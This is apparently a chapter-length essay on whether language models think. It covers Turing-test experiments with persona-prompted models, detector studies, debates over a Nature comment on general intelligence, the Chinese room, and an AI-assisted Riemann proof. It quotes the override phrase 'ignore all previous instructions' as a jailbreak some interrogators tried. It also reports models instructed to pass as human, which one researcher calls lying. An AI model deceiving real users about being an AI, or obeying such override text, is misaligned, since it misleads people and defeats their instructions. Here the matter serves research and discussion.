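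*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the first experiments in which a machine passed a Turing test with the interrogator talking to it and a person at the same time. Jones and Bergen released the results of five-minute games as a preprint in March 2025 and added longer games in the journal version in May 2026.

### The experiment

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego. To see whether the results would hold elsewhere, they then recruited 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays study participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chats side by side, knew that one witness was a person and the other an AI system, and could send messages of up to 300 characters. After at most five minutes,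 the interrogator chose the witness who seemed human, rated their own confidence and gave a reason. The programs paused before each reply, with longer pauses for longer messages, so that their speed wouldn't reveal which witness was the AI. This produced 1,023 usable games, with a median of only eight messages per conversation.

Jones and Bergen tested two leading models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with two prompts each. The minimal prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included recent news and details of the game. The persona prompt also told the model to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose that persona after trying five prompts and seven models. For comparison, they also ran ELIZA, and the older GPT-4o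 with the minimal prompt.

The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Online participants | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
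| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

### What counts as a pass

The usual rule is that a machine passes if interrogators pick out the person no more often than they would by guessing. A pass therefore means that the experiment failed to find a difference, which can happen because bored judges click at random or because there are too few games. LLaMa-3.1 with the persona prompt passed with undergraduates by winning 49 of its 108 games. But with that many games, the margin of error on its win rate runs from about 36 to 55 percent, so the undergraduates might have been able to spot the person nearly two times in three. GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt won 32 of its 76 games with the online participants, which also wasn't significantly worse than chance.

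Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check whether interrogators were paying attention. Interrogators picked the person over ELIZA 77 percent of the time, so most of them were, and five minutes was long enough for them to identify a weak machine. It might still have been too short for them to notice a subtler difference.

A win rate well above 50 percent is much stronger evidence, because random clicking or too few games would be unlikely to produce it. GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt won 185 of 254 games, or 73 percent. Jones and Bergen had registered the hypothesis that the win rate would exceed 50 percent before collecting the data, and it held in both groups. This is an odd way to pass, since interrogators who choose the machine that often are responding to some difference between the witnesses and labeling the wrong one "human". Jones and Bergen reply that if two real people competed,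 one of them might also come across as human more often than the other.

Including a real person in each game also makes the test harder for the machine. In a game with only one witness, every machine passes if the interrogator calls everyone human. The largest game of that kind, "Human or Not?", drew more than 1.5 million players for two-minute chats. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that its players identified their partner correctly 68 percent of the time overall and 60 percent of the time when the partner was a bot.

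Jones and Bergen didn't run the game between a man and a woman that Turing used as his baseline. Some people instead use his forecast for the year 2000 as the pass mark, which would require a win rate of only 30 percent. Both leading models beat that even with the minimal prompt, but ELIZA came within three points of it with the online participants, which is a good reason not to use it as the pass mark. Wellyanto and colleagues also point out that Turing offered the figure as a prediction, not as the criterion.

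### How the judges decided

Interrogators mostly chatted with the witnesses rather than asking for a sonnet, a sum or a chess move, as Turing had imagined. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences in half of them. They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19 percent and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Some explained their verdicts by writing that they could "just tell," but the most common reason was linguistic style, such as a typo or a casual phrase (27 percent), followed by the flow of the conversation (23 percent).

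Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to override the model's instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions." Few of them did this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily answer such questions because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces.

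One of the most reliable reasons for choosing a witness as the human was that the witness didn't know something. Interrogators in 2025 expected a machine to be polite and well informed, so ignorance and rudeness seemed human. This accounts for some of ELIZA's wins. One interrogator picked it because "I don't think AI would be so rude." It may also help explain why GPT-4o, a much more capable program, did no better than ELIZA when it wasn't given a persona.

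Jones and Bergen conclude that interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of what people and AI are like. Those ideas change, so the same transcripts might get different verdicts in a few years.

### Longer games and newer models

Jones and Bergen repeated the five-minute experiment with games that always lasted fifteen minutes. They recruited 205 new online participants, who completed 396 games with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59 percent of its games, barely above chance by their statistical test, and LLaMa-3.1 won 56 percent. ELIZA fell to 17 percent. LLaMa-3.1 had won 65 percent of its five-minute games with people from the same website. The extra time may have helped interrogators a little, but a drop of that size could also be luck.

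*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports a three-party test run in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen predicted that the model would fail, because Finnish makes up little of the text that models train on and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. But of 36 judges, 17 picked the person, 16 picked the model and 3 were undecided. So few games can't rule out a moderate ability to tell the two apart, and the test didn't include a weak machine like ELIZA for comparison. Most tellingly, in the 23 exchanges where a judge cited colloquial Finnish as the sign of a human writer, the judge was right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6.

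The judges in Finland could ask anything they liked, with no time limit, and the games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. In 1952, Turing said it would take at least 100 years for a machine to pass with no questions barred. The Finnish test came fairly close to that after 74 years, though its volunteer judges typically asked about five questions each.

ChatGPT 5.2 also wrote its own persona. Discussing the earlier experiments in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen had said that models can appear humanlike but may be less able to figure out what it would take. When Segersven and Henttonen asked ChatGPT 5.2 for a prompt that would make a model believable as a person, it figured this out quite well. Its prompt set the goal "not to appear intelligent or helpful" but to pass for an ordinary person, one who hesitates, forgets details and avoids balanced, analytical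 arguments. (The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which may have helped.)

Wellyanto and colleagues made the task harder by having a system imitate a member of their own team, with that person's friends and colleagues as judges. The system could draw on ten years of the team member's private messages. When it competed with a friend who was also imitating the team member, judges picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the real team member, judges picked the real one in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, both results are compatible with guessing. In the rounds against a friend, the machine and the person were both pretending, as in Turing's original game but not in Jones and Bergen's tests.

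Machines do less well in some other formats. Di Maio and colleagues put 17 people and 19 LLMs into three-minute group chats of four, and the people only sometimes mistook a model for a person. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken conversation systems, human judges were right about 73 percent of the time. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected 72,191 judgments on 37 AI systems across conversation, image captioning and four other tasks, and they report that the gap between people and AI is narrowing.

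### Differences that the judges missed

Interrogators may fail to tell two witnesses apart because the conversations don't differ in any useful way, or because the interrogators miss the differences. Jones later helped to find out which was true of his own experiment. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) had machines pick the human witness in 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games. GPTZero, a commercial detector that measures how predictable a text is to a language model, was right 89 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 76 percent, while the original interrogators had been right on 55 percent of the same pairs.

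So the conversations did differ, and people mostly missed it. The persona prompt made the difference harder for the LLM judges to detect, too. Their accuracy fell to a little under 60 percent on witnesses with a persona, while GPTZero did about as well as before. GPTZero had trouble only with ELIZA, which it detected 59 percent of the time, while Claude and GPT-5.5 detected it every time. Hager and colleagues infer that GPTZero detects LLMs rather than machines in general. They also warn that the newer models may have been trained on text from the older ones, which would make the comparison with people somewhat unfair.

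Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separated the two explanations with a simpler task. Each of 3,824 people read a short story and two correct answers to a question about one of its characters. A person had written one answer, and GPT-4 or GPT-5, with no instruction to seem human, had written the other. People told the answers apart better than chance with both models, but less well with GPT-5. One reason is that they kept treating longer answers as the machine's, which worked for GPT-4 but not for GPT-5. On a sensitivity scale where zero means guessing, people scored 0.77 when asked to find GPT-5's answer and 0.27 when asked to find the person's. When GPT-5 was the judge, it scored about 2 on both tasks, relying on clues such as dense punctuation and a lack of typos.

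These results suggest that passing depends on the judge as well as the machine. GPT-4.5 passed when undergraduates were the judges, but the same replies would have failed if GPTZero had been the judge, and nobody would say that it was thinking in only one case. Being caught by GPTZero is also not meaningful evidence that a machine doesn't think, because predictable wording and tidy punctuation have very little to do with thinking.

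### Too easy and too hard

Long before LLMs, critics said that the Turing test was too easy because people see minds where there aren't any. Jones and Bergen think their data partly confirm this. ELIZA beat a real person in 31 of 133 games, which is a lot for a program that turns statements into questions. They add that a machine can't win a three-party game on simple tricks alone, since it has to seem more human than half of the people it meets. But tricks can still give a machine an advantage if the people aren't using them. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have equaled GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Still, using slang doesn't enable a program to reply relevantly to whatever a stranger types. The models could do that and ELIZA usually couldn't, which probably explains most of the gap between ELIZA's 23 percent win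 rate and GPT-4.5's 73 percent.

Other critics said the test was too hard because the machine has to deceive, while the person only has to be honest. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models" in UC San Diego's account. An LLM not told to pretend would admit to being an AI and lose at once, so the invoice agent could lose even if it described its repair truthfully.

Both objections can be correct, since one is about machines that pass without thinking and the other is about machines that think but fail. Turing accepted that a thinking machine could fail. He knew that a machine would have to hide its skill at arithmetic to pass, but he probably didn't foresee how much else it would have to hide.

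Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. He says the models won by making humanlike mistakes, not by showing the mathematical and logical skills he thinks Turing had in mind. In 1950, a machine would have given itself away mainly by its lack of intelligence. Once computers could do sums and play chess, those skills stopped counting as signs of a person, and interrogators turned to personality and tone. Segersven and Henttonen would narrow the claim further and say the test measures whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community. In an earlier test among rock climbers, Segersven and a colleague found that an LLM could produce the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

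### Rapaport's defense

In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) accepts that LLMs may not be intelligent but argues that Turing was right anyway. He reads the test as describing how people will react to a machine that seems intelligent, rather than what intelligence is. He thinks that whether people take an LLM to be intelligent matters more than whether it "really" is. He compares the interrogator to a judge on a television cooking show, where the winning dish is the one the judges prefer, and a judge who hates blue cheese may reject an excellent dish that contains it. Like Turing, he adds that people judge each other without looking inside.

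Rapaport distinguishes "credulous" judges, who have an ordinary conversation and don't look for faults, from "incredulous" ones, typically experts, who probe for abilities they consider part of intelligence. LLMs satisfy credulous judges but, in his view, still fail with incredulous ones. He lists 18 requirements, including making and carrying out its own plans, remembering what it has been told, caring about truth and having a model of the world. He urges everyone to judge incredulously because people who think a machine is intelligent also tend to believe it, even when it is wrong. For example, when Rapaport searched for the actor David Alan Grier, Google's AI overview merged the actor with a professor of the same name.

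That advice is sound, but it doesn't depend on any machine having passed a Turing test. Someone reading a search summary already knows that a machine wrote it and needs to know whether it is true. The rest of the defense makes the word "intelligent" less informative. If intelligence is in the eye of the judge, as Rapaport says, then an engineer who tells a manager "the agent is intelligent" is mainly describing their own impression of it.

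Rapaport doesn't quite stick to this view himself. An incredulous judge needs a list of requirements, and such a list is already a partial account of what intelligence is. He says that whether LLMs are really intelligent is irrelevant to how people should deal with them. But a user deciding how far to trust a system needs to know whether it remembers what it was told and checks what it says, and both are on his list or close to it. Some of the list is also out of date. He writes that LLMs only react and can't make plans for themselves to carry out, but agents now plan and carry out long software jobs. Rapaport expected some of his items to become outdated in this way, and people can at least test them one at a time.

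### Whether the game still stands in for the question

The question Turing proposed to replace "Can machines think?" now has an answer, at least in its standard form. With a suitable persona, a good model can hold a typed conversation of five or fifteen minutes in which lay interrogators cannot tell which participant is the person. This has left the original question about as open as it was before.

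In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, GPT-4.5 won 36 percent of its games with a minimal prompt and 73 percent with a persona prompt, which included a few lines about being shy and using slang. The network had the same knowledge and ability to reason both times, so if win rates measured thinking, those lines would have doubled it. Jones and Bergen argue that needing a prompt doesn't invalidate the pass, since every program needs instructions and developers could train the same manner into a model. They are right, but the extra instructions mainly changed how the model came across, which is what the interrogators were judging.

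A defender of Turing could answer that the persona only revealed an ability the model already had. Turing claimed that passing the test was enough to show thinking, but he did not claim that the win rate measured how much thinking there was. The argument then depends on whether anything could keep up such a conversation without thinking. Philosophers have disputed this using thought experiments such as a giant look-up table and a man in a room following rules for manipulating Chinese symbols.

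Even on that view, these games are weaker evidence than Turing had reason to expect. He had an oral examination in mind, but most of Jones and Bergen's interrogators asked no intellectual questions. Recent models do best on such questions, though in this game a model that answered them too well would risk revealing that it was a machine. Giving an agent a hard problem and letting it do its best is therefore a better way to learn what it can work out.

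## Whether behaviour is enough to call an agent intelligent

In February 2026, four academics argued in a *Nature* comment article that language models had already solved enough hard problems to count as generally intelligent. They were the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests). Philosophers debated the argument at length online, and many thought it was obviously wrong.

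### The argument

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on a philosophy news site, quotes the main steps, and Johnson gives a fuller account for the University of California. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence has no sharp boundary, and any exact threshold would be arbitrary.
2. People can still recognize clear cases. Human beings have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it even though it is superhuman at arithmetic.
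3. Nobody looks inside other people's heads to check that they understand. People infer intelligence from what others do, say and solve. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates.
4. Fairness requires the same standard for machines.
5. The best LLMs perform about as well as human experts in several fields, which is more than anyone demands before calling a person intelligent.
6. The best LLMs therefore have general intelligence.

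They use "general" to mean both breadth (ability across areas such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within each area). They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what passing a Turing test takes. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and they don't require the third because hardly any person would meet it.

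They also say that general intelligence does not require being right about everything, mastering every field, working like a human brain, or outdoing people. Chen's own summary is conditional: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

People can agree that a person is intelligent and a calculator isn't, and still disagree about LLMs, just as they could with Newton and the brick. An LLM resembles a person in the breadth of what it can do, but like a calculator it has no body, childhood or projects of its own. The argument therefore works only if people also agree that breadth is the difference that matters.

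### Whether it manages without a definition

In Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on another philosophy blog, a reader quotes the comment's description of its method. Chen and his coauthors say they won't stipulate a definition, and they work out the contours of the concept from cases, "from Einstein to aliens to oracles". But they start from an informal definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do".

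Some critics say that general intelligence requires a body, since some of the cognitive tasks people do involve moving around and handling things. Chen and his coauthors call this an anthropocentric bias. They say people would think a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to them by radio, and that Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for dealing with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, finds something "shifty" in how they use their definition of general intelligence. He says it was anthropocentric to begin with, because it measures a system against what people can do. The alien might well be intelligent, but if it can't control a body, it lacks part of what people can do and so doesn't have general intelligence as they defined it. Will Conner, another commenter, adds that Chen and his coauthors switch here from "general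 intelligence" to plain "intelligence", and that Hawking had a body.

Chen and his coauthors could reply that "almost all" leaves room for exceptions, or that moving a limb isn't a cognitive task. Either reply would leave the definition unchanged, but only by deciding which human abilities count toward intelligence, which is largely what people wanted a definition to settle. They could also say that the definition was only a starting point, which cases like the alien correct. That is a respectable way to work out a concept, but it persuades only readers who react to the alien as they do, and they then can't conclude that LLMs meet the opening definition.

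The same difficulty applies to goals. The comment concedes that LLMs don't form goals independently and that even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. It compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked, and concludes that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. Conner thinks general intelligence may well require forming new goals in new situations, and says the comment offers hardly any argument against this. A reader on Leiter Reports argues that in an open-ended situation nobody has specified the task, so a system that can't decide what is worth doing only has a set of abilities for someone else to choose from.

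The invoice agent doesn't fit neatly into either position. Someone assigned it the bug, but nobody told it to search the code first, suspect the time zone or run the tests again. It set those smaller goals itself. Except that she can quit, a programmer who fixes only the bugs her manager assigns is in much the same situation at work.

So the argument works without an exact definition, but it still requires deciding, for each ability that LLMs lack, whether an agent needs it to count as intelligent. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply to the comment, suggests that no single decision will do, because human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities that LLMs have in one sense and lack in another. It also criticises the comment for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a term that many people use for superintelligence and that brings to mind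 Commander Data from *Star Trek*.

### The look-up table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would give all the right answers without being intelligent. Its builders write out every sensible conversation up to a certain length and store them in an enormous table. Each time the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the one so far and prints the next line. It would pass any Turing test of that length.

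The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, uses the lookup table to argue against the comment's opening definition. He says that a large enough table could do any task that consists of typed questions and answers, but that no one would call it at all intelligent, and that only its programmers were.

The usual reply is that nobody could build such a table. Suppose a conversation is 1,000 characters long, with an average of only two sensible choices for each character. The table would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰¹, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, concludes that any system people can build that passes a demanding test must be doing something more interesting than looking up answers. He makes a similar point about LLMs. Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion adjustable values, takes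 up about 140 gigabytes. Its training text took up between 4 and 15 terabytes, 30 to 100 times as much, so the model can't simply have stored it all, though models do memorize some passages. Gilestro acknowledges that this doesn't show the model understands anything, since an ordinary file-compression program also shrinks text.

Maudlin thinks the size of the lookup table is irrelevant. He says that once an unintelligent system can produce the right behavior in principle, how large it has to be is an open question, and LLMs prove that it can be smaller than the universe.

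He is right that "intelligent" can't just mean "gives the right answers". But Chen and his coauthors mostly treat behavior as evidence of intelligence, and the table is a weak objection to that. Footprints in fresh snow are good evidence that someone walked past, even though they could be faked. And using LLMs as an example of an unintelligent system that gives good answers assumes that they are unintelligent.

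### Where the answers came from

Maudlin has a better argument, which is that fairness doesn't require people to ignore what they know about a machine's origin. He says he can tell at a glance that a piece of fruit in a grocery store was grown, but a glance would no longer be enough if he knew that many people had been making things that look like fruit. In the same way, people credit each other with intelligence because they have good reason to think that others' minds work much like their own. If an answer came from a person with a normal brain and no phone, that is relevant evidence, and so is the fact that a large team of engineers built the machine. Maudlin would be more willing to infer intelligence in a silicon-based alien, because it would presumably have evolved.

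This seriously weakens the step about fairness. Weighing all the evidence by the same rules can lead to different conclusions about a person and a machine that behave alike. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can probably also interview a client, but we can't assume the same of GPT-4, which also passed.

Still, a suspicious shopper can cut the fruit open. Its possible origin affects how much more evidence she needs, without settling what it is. Gilestro sets this out with Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in terms of odds:

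odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the system is intelligent ÷ probability of the evidence if it isn't)

Suppose a skeptic has specified what he means by "intelligent" and puts the odds that a certain LLM qualifies at 1 to 100 because he knows how engineers made it. If he then sees it do something he considers 50 times more likely from an intelligent system than from an unintelligent one, his odds rise to 1 to 2. A second, independent finding of the same strength would raise them to 25 to 1. The evidence can come from the model's internals as well as its behavior.

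Gilestro accepts that how a system was built is evidence of whether it is intelligent. To show how much weight people may be giving this evidence, he imagines an existing LLM turning up in an alien probe with no record of how it was made. Its answers and internal workings would be unchanged, but he suspects that many readers would think it more likely to be intelligent.

Maudlin could accept most of this. When another commenter asked whether good enough output alone could ever persuade him, he answered, "No, of course not." But by his own account, evidence that a model works in ways "appropriately similar" to people should count. He doesn't say how similar the model would need to be, and he admits that no one yet understands how people do it.

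*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a reply in *Nature*, argues that Chen et al. compare people and LLMs as if both were black boxes, when only the human mind is one. Vannacci's reasons are that nobody fully understands how the mind works and that no other explanation of its behavior could replace intelligence. Engineers do know the principle behind LLMs, which is statistical prediction of tokens, and Vannacci considers that explanation sufficient. On this view, establishing artificial general intelligence would require evidence that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behavior.

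No machine could meet this condition, however able it was, because everything a machine does comes from its mechanism. The same is presumably true of people, so if neuroscientists finished explaining the brain, nobody would count as intelligent by Vannacci's reasoning. One explanation also doesn't always rule out another. Newman's mosaics, for example, were both colored stones and pictures. And knowing how engineers trained a network is different from knowing what the trained network does. In Johnson's account, Leon Bergen says "we do not understand why we were successful."

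### The Chinese room

Gilestro's reply to the look-up table is that real systems must be doing something more interesting. That reply doesn't help against a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows the rules, which depend only on the shapes of the symbols, to work out which symbols to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, so running the right program can't be enough for understanding. The rules can be as sophisticated as anyone likes, and could even be the arithmetic of an LLM.

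The best-known answer, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the room, and the whole room might understand Chinese. Searle responded that the man could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors, making him the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Gilestro defends the systems reply by pointing out that people understand language even though no single neuron does, so a whole can have understanding that its parts lack.

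This shows that Searle can't conclude that the room doesn't understand just because the man doesn't, but it gives no reason to think that the room does. The picture of a man consulting a book also understates the scale of the computation. If he carried out the arithmetic of a model with 70 billion parameters at one step per second, he would need more than 4,000 years to produce each token. It is hard to trust anyone's intuition about whether such a process would understand anything.

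Searle's argument was about understanding, while Chen and his coauthors claim that LLMs have intelligence, so both could be right. Calling something intelligent when it understands nothing sounds odd because people nearly always have both. Chen and his coauthors try to connect the two by setting a low bar for one part of understanding, having a model of the world, which they say takes only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Ali Hasan, another commenter on Daily Nous, notes that this conflicts with the Chinese room and that their comment doesn't address the conflict. He has a point, because the man in the room could also answer "what if" questions if his rulebook covered them.

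### Denials that no evidence could change

A critic can also accept that a machine did something impressive but deny that it counts as evidence of intelligence. Gilestro calls one version of this the mimicry trap. Someone is already committed to the view that a certain kind of thing can't be intelligent. When it does something that would count as evidence of intelligence in anything else, they call it imitation. Any of these steps can be reasonable on its own, but the reasoning becomes a trap when no possible evidence could change the verdict.

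Gilestro finds examples of this pattern from long before computers. In 1772, eighteen prominent men in Boston questioned Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman, because printers didn't believe she could have written her own poems. They certified that she had. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Jefferson didn't identify any flaw that better poems might have corrected. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing the form of a mistake, not the wrongs done to anyone. In another of his examples, bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for sugar, then did it themselves with the closest ball rather than the one they had seen moved. He says skeptics have attributed each finding of this kind to reflex.

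His remedy, the concession test, is to ask the skeptic what would change their mind. The answer must be testable and must count as evidence of intelligence in a human or an animal, and the skeptic has to commit to it before the results come in.

Vannacci does state a condition in advance, but it fails the requirement about humans and animals, since a fully explained person wouldn't meet it. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, argue that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, and that AI systems do not cooperate or negotiate meaning. People can test whether AI systems do either, for example by giving several agents a job that none of them could finish alone. But they also call the comparison a category error. If it is one, no result could show that AI matches human intelligence or that it falls short, and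 they clearly think that it falls short.

Gilestro argues mainly against the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who holds that LLMs have agency without intelligence. In Gilestro's reconstruction, Floridi argues that intelligence requires working with meanings and that LLMs work only with the formal structure of text, so they are not intelligent however well they perform. The conclusion follows from the premises, but Gilestro says that Floridi never specifies what an LLM would have to do to show that it was working with meanings.

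That is a fair complaint if Floridi is making a prediction about what LLMs can do. If he is explaining how he uses the word "intelligence", we shouldn't expect an experiment to refute him, just as none could refute someone who reserves "swimming" for animals. No experiment could refute Gilestro's own definition either. He defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in many environments, especially new ones, through flexible and appropriate behaviour. He acknowledges that a system that does this is intelligent by definition. He says he doesn't claim this is the only legitimate meaning, and that he wants critics to specify what else they require.

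People who believe LLMs are intelligent and have a reply to every failure should also be able to name a failure that would count against their view. Chen and his coauthors excuse false statements by LLMs because people have false memories, and slow learning because a chess master who took ten years is as good as one who took a single year. Both replies are reasonable. Brian Leiter, the law professor who runs Leiter Reports, suggests a failure that might count. He says that LLMs decide legal cases more like law students than like judges, because judges leave some of their real reasons out of their written opinions. One reader answered that this sounds like ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. Someone could test that by telling a model about the unwritten reasons and seeing whether its decisions came closer to those of real judges.

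### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero. Mathematicians use those zeros to estimate how often prime numbers occur. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and he wrote no conventional paper. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records four checks of all this code, including one by a second, independently written program, and none found an error.

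This is a harder case for skeptics than an exam. A model can pass an exam partly because it has seen similar questions with their answers, but there was no existing proof for Claude to repeat. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

Chen and his coauthors have to count proving the Riemann hypothesis as very strong evidence of general intelligence, since it belongs in their superhuman tier if anything does. But by their own reasoning it can't be enough, because they denied general intelligence to the calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. Williams suggests that the ability to prove the hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle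 to plan a wedding. Chen's case for generality therefore still depends on everything else the models do.

Maudlin has to say that even this proof doesn't show intelligence by itself. But he can't explain it the way he explained the look-up table, where the intelligence belonged to the people who filled in the answers, because nobody had this answer to fill in. He could compare Claude to evolution, which produced the eye without any intelligence. That would be consistent, but it is a claim about how Claude found the proof, so he would need evidence about what happened inside the model.

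This case is less of a problem for Searle's view than it looks, because a Lean proof is correct if its symbols follow the rules, and the programs that check it don't need to understand prime numbers. But finding a proof is very different from checking one. A follower of Searle has to accept that Claude could help find this proof without any understanding, which makes understanding seem less necessary for mathematics than most mathematicians would have thought.

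The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people should be able to share a proof, follow it and gain insight from it, and that AI proofs have failed to make this possible. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof is about 60,000 pages long. Rubinstein has begun a readable guide to it, but his draft still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. This matters to mathematicians who hoped to learn something from the proof, but it is weak evidence about whether Claude is intelligent, since brilliant people have also written proofs that hardly anyone could follow.

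### How much the human guidance matters

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) calls the result amazing but denies that it means AGI has arrived. If it had, he argues, the process would not have required a human mathematician to guide it. He describes months of collaboration driven by an exceptionally talented mathematician, and as far as he can tell, current AI could not have produced the result alone.

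*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's account of the work, which gives a good idea of who did what. Alpöge was combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem. Then, he says, Claude "began to leave me in awe". The proof derives from an argument that the mathematician Stepanov made about a related problem. His argument relies on multiplicity, roughly how many times over a function is zero at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Together, Alpöge and Claude arrived at the idea of imitating multiplicity with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude suggested making the chain √X links long for a sum over the primes up to X. Alpöge expected that one-line suggestion to make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs. He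 has also written that he has little mastery of one of the fields the proof draws on, so the parts that use it are unlikely to have come from him.

If a graduate student had contributed what Claude did, under a supervisor who chose the direction, no one would use the supervisor's help to argue that the student wasn't intelligent. Marcus's standard for AGI is therefore stricter than the one people apply to each other. He is entitled to set it, since "AGI" is a term of art and he may want it to mean a system that can do such work unaided. Chen and his coauthors don't require this, so they and Marcus could agree on who contributed each step of the proof and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

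The guidance does weaken the proof as evidence about Claude alone, because a joint success shows what the pair could do. Gilestro says that his strongest claims about intelligence apply to complete systems, including ones in which a model works alongside people, and that very few apply to a model fresh from its initial training. On that view, "intelligent" most naturally describes Alpöge and Claude together, which hardly anyone would dispute.

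Marcus's belief that current AI couldn't have done it alone is more useful than his remark about AGI, because people can test something close to it. They could give the same model only the statements of other famous open problems, and give some of the same problems to ordinary mathematicians, each working with the model. If the model did as well alone as it did with a mathematician, the guidance would matter much less than he thinks.

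## How the models work, and the text that is labelled "thinking"

The colleague in the invoice example objects that an LLM only predicts the next token, and that predicting tokens isn't thinking. No proof or benchmark score will answer this objection, because he can accept that the agent's repair is correct and still object to the process that produced it. Assessing his objection takes evidence about how the models work.

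### Predicting the next word

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, gave a careful version of this objection in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). Given "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a model continues with "Neil Armstrong". Given "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", it continues with "the Shire". The first completion is historical fact and the second comes from a novel, but in both cases the model returns words that are likely to come next in the kind of text it trained on. Shanahan concludes that the bare model has no beliefs in the full sense, because belief involves being able to check a claim against the world and change one's mind.

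He doesn't extend this conclusion to everything engineers build around a model. A system that can look things up, use a camera or control a robot can find out that it was wrong, and Shanahan thinks talk of belief becomes more appropriate the more a system can do this. Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that act, observe the effects and adapt to this feedback, which is much of what Shanahan found missing from the bare model. If the guess about London time had been wrong, a failed test would have led the invoice agent to try something else. On Shanahan's view, then, the engineer has better grounds for saying that the agent believed the time zone was at fault than for saying that the model did.

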